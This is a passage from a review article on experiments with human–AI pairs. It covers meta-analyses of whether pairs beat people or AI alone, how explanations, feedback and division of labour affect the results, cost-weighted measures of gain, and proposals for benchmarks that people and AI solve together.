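| Based on | The same 370 effect sizes | 171 effect sizes, 54 experiments |

Both found augmentation without synergy on average, although they share almost no studies. The drop from −0.23 to −0.35 is small enough to be due to chance. Without eight outlying experiments, the newer figure is −0.20.

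The number of effect sizes falls sharply for synergy because only 54 of the 451 experiments with generative AI also tested the AI alone. The other 88% can't show whether adding a person improved on the AI's own performance. Those 54 may also differ from the rest in other ways.

Synergy can be common even when the average effect is negative. In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, 140 of 315 comparisons (44%) on decision tasks scored by accuracy favoured the pair over its better member. They acknowledge that they weighted experiments by variation between participants and ignored variation between questions, although some experiments used 500 images and others 15. Some of the large differences they found between experiments therefore probably come from which questions each one used.

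The augmentation figures may be too high. In both reviews, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The synergy figures showed no clear sign of this, but they may be slightly too low because both reviews used the same data to choose the better partner and to compare the pairing with it.

*AutoAnalysis* also depends on its agents' accuracy. They screened 15,495 records and read 2,403 papers to find the 420. A separate auditing agent, built on another company's model, checked the numbers extracted from 30 papers and found no mistakes. That is reassuring, but with a sample of 30, up to about 10% of papers could still have extraction mistakes. The system accepts only peer-reviewed work, so most of the experiments it includes must have used models well behind those of late 2026.

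### When pairs did better

In the 2024 review, the strongest predictor of synergy was which partner did better alone. Average synergy was 0.46 when people were stronger and −0.54 when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

That may be true, but the pattern can arise even if everyone's judgement is equally good. Suppose people keep 80% of their right answers when the AI is wrong, and adopt 50% of the AI's right answers when they are wrong themselves:

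| Out of 100 questions | Person stronger | AI stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 |
| Only the person right | 20 | 10 |
| Only the AI right | 10 | 20 |
| Person alone | 70 | 60 |
| AI alone | 60 | 70 |
| Pair | 50 + 16 + 5 = 71 | 50 + 8 + 10 = 68 |
| Synergy | +1 | −2 |

The person making the final decision tends to favour their own answers, which does little harm when they are the stronger partner but a lot when they aren't. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the review. If models keep improving, more pairings will fall in the right-hand column.

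Average synergy also varied by task type, from 0.19 for creation tasks, which have open-ended answers, to −0.27 for decision tasks. The 0.19 is uncertain because it comes from only 34 effect sizes. The relative strength of people and AI may explain some of the gap. On creation tasks, pairs beat the AI alone by 1.07 but people alone by only 0.52, so people were usually the stronger partner. These results came before most people had access to good text generators. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI performed about equally well on creation tasks, so people may no longer have that advantage.

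Dividing the work looks promising, but the 2024 review had only three experiments in which people and AI each had a set part of the task. In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on its analysis of a patient, and the AI then made the final assessment. These assessments were right 93% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI alone and 75% for the therapists. In another, an AI classified the images it expected to do better on and passed the rest to people. Together they reached 84% accuracy, compared with 75% for the AI and 67% for people, a much larger gain than the language-model routers achieved. In the third, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted, and the edited summaries scored slightly lower than those people wrote themselves (5.5 against 5.8 out of 7).

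*AutoAnalysis* found that division of labour was associated with more augmentation and more synergy. But the synergy result (p = 0.031) is one of many such tests, and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons, so it could easily be a false positive. Researchers may also divide the work mainly on tasks that are easy to divide.

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that deliberately create a difference between the partners. Hemmer and colleagues asked people to estimate house prices with help from a model that had only tabular data. Showing people a photograph of the house increased both the potential for improvement and the improvement achieved, and the pair did better than either the person or the model alone.

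### Explanations and feedback

The two reviews' findings on explanations seem to conflict. In the 2024 review, synergy was about the same with explanations (−0.25) as without them (−0.21), while in the 2026 review, explanations were associated with more augmentation. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues suggests how both findings could be true.

Bansal and colleagues noticed that earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations had used AI that was more accurate than the people. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will raise their scores, even if they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. So they chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The AI scored 84% on beer and book reviews and 65% on logic questions from the US law school admission test. Participants earned the largest bonuses for scores they couldn't reach by simply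 copying the AI.

Participants worked alone, with the AI's verdict and confidence, or with an explanation as well. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words behind the verdict. For logic questions, it was a short argument written by one of the researchers. Every kind of pairing beat both people alone and the AI alone, but adding an explanation of any kind didn't significantly improve on showing just the verdict and confidence. On beer reviews, pairs scored 89% without an explanation and 88% with an explanation of the verdict.

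On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's verdict raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the average hid both effects. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes for themselves. That ability also helps explain why the AI's help raised scores by only 2% on book reviews, compared with 20% on logic questions.

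The sample was designed to favour pairs, so it shows that synergy is possible but not how common it is. The logic result is also based on only 20 questions, of which the AI got 13 right, and adding participants could not have made up for having so few questions.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest another reason for the poor averages. They re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that most experiments gave people no chance to learn. The typical study had a single session of about 30 questions with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 told participants the right answers as they went along. Even with feedback, participants would have very little to learn from, because an AI that is right 84% of the time makes only about five mistakes in 30 questions.

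They compared synergy with and without feedback:

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Studies with explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the right answers. This is plausible, but the 0.30 rests on 24 effect sizes from just four papers, one of them by Bansal and colleagues. (The two teams also count explanations differently, finding them in 142 and 172 of the same 370 effect sizes.)

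The experiment by Bansal and colleagues gives only partial support. Participants learned the right answer after every question, and every pairing achieved synergy, as Berger and colleagues would expect. But the two partners were equally accurate, which could have been enough to produce the synergy. The researchers also assigned explanations at random, and the explanations added nothing, even with feedback.

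None of the 74 papers randomly varied feedback. A direct test would assign people to four groups, one for each combination of feedback or no feedback and explanations or no explanations. It would then turn feedback off for everyone and compare the groups' scores on a final set of questions. The answer would matter most in jobs where people learn outcomes quickly. A doctor who learns months later, or never, whether a diagnosis was right works in conditions closer to the experiments without feedback.

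### Cost, reliability and responsibility

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that beating both partners is a poor goal by itself. They call this complementarity, while Vaccaro and colleagues call it synergy. The usual definition gives a pair 1 if it makes fewer errors than either member and 0 otherwise, so a gain of a tenth of a point counts as much as a gain of 20 points. Two partners who both perform very badly can also pass by doing slightly better together. A good average can also hide worse results for some groups of people.

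Ferrario and colleagues accept that a continuous measure could replace the yes-or-no one. Reporting the gain in points, with its margin of error and the pair's own score, answers that part of the objection. Cost needs something more, and they propose subtracting it:

Net gain = gain − λ × cost

Here λ is the smallest improvement that an institution would accept for each unit of cost. Suppose that over 100 cases, a pair makes 2 fewer errors than its better member but takes 100 more minutes, or 50 minutes per error avoided. A hospital willing to spend an hour to avoid one error would use the pair, but one willing to spend only half an hour wouldn't. An institution has to choose λ and state it to use the formula.

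Some errors are much worse than others. On 1,000 scans, a model might miss 10 cancers and raise 40 false alarms, while a pair misses 4 and raises 60. The pair makes more errors (64 against 50), so it has negative synergy when measured by accuracy. But if missing a cancer is as bad as ten false alarms, the model's errors are equivalent to 140 false alarms and the pair's to 100. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend weighting errors this way.

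A single experiment is weak evidence of reliability, because people learn and companies update their models. Ferrario and colleagues therefore treat past synergy as one piece of evidence that a way of working is dependable, alongside training, monitoring and fresh tests after each update. They advise regulators not to require synergy, which makes sense because a way of working can be reliable without it. If a model made no mistakes, deferring to it would be perfectly reliable, even though no pairing could outperform it.

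Responsibility is harder to express as a formula. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) includes accountability and equity in its framework for designing teams. A person who is accountable for a decision must be able to catch the AI's errors. Bansal and colleagues warn that explanations could reassure a doctor into accepting whatever the AI recommends, which would leave the doctor responsible in name only. A good check for this is the share of the AI's errors that the person corrects.

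### Benchmarks for pairs

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose *centaur evaluations*, benchmarks that people and AI solve together. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they hope such tests will change what developers build. They also expect them to be more realistic than tests of AI alone and to measure qualities such as helpfulness directly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where both are researchers, lists its own centaur evaluations as in preparation.

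*CentaurEval* (2025) compares people alone, AI alone and the two together on programming tasks. Its most successful participants tended to work out solutions jointly with the AI instead of just giving it instructions. Working this way may have helped them, or stronger programmers may be more able to do it.

A benchmark of human-AI pairs can rank models by the pair's score or by synergy. In *ChatBench*, GPT-4o would rank first by the pair's score, but Llama would rank first by synergy, because people with GPT-4o usually did worse than GPT-4o alone. A developer could also raise synergy by making a model worse. Someone choosing a model to work with needs the pair's score, along with the solo scores to show whether the person contributed.

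A model can rank first on the pair's score even if its users just copy its answers. The benchmark would then favor the same models as one that tests models alone, and developers would have no new reason to build models that work better with people.

Comparing models this way would also require many participants. If users' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a study needs about 175 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points between two models. Ten models would need 1,750 people, randomly assigned so that no model gets the better users, and each new version would need more. Having everyone try several models would reduce the number, though habits learned with one model could affect how people use the next.

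Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring what people learn, how much effort they spend and how well the pair recovers from mistakes. They acknowledge that the established methods rely on surveys and trained observers, which would be hard to use on a leaderboard with hundreds of entries. Automatic measures from chat logs would take less work, but researchers would first have to show that they measure the right things.

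The choice of tasks may do more to prevent copying than the choice of score. If the person has information the model lacks, as with the photographs of houses, the pair can't do its best unless the person uses it. A benchmark built from such tasks would reward models that ask for the missing information and use the reply well.
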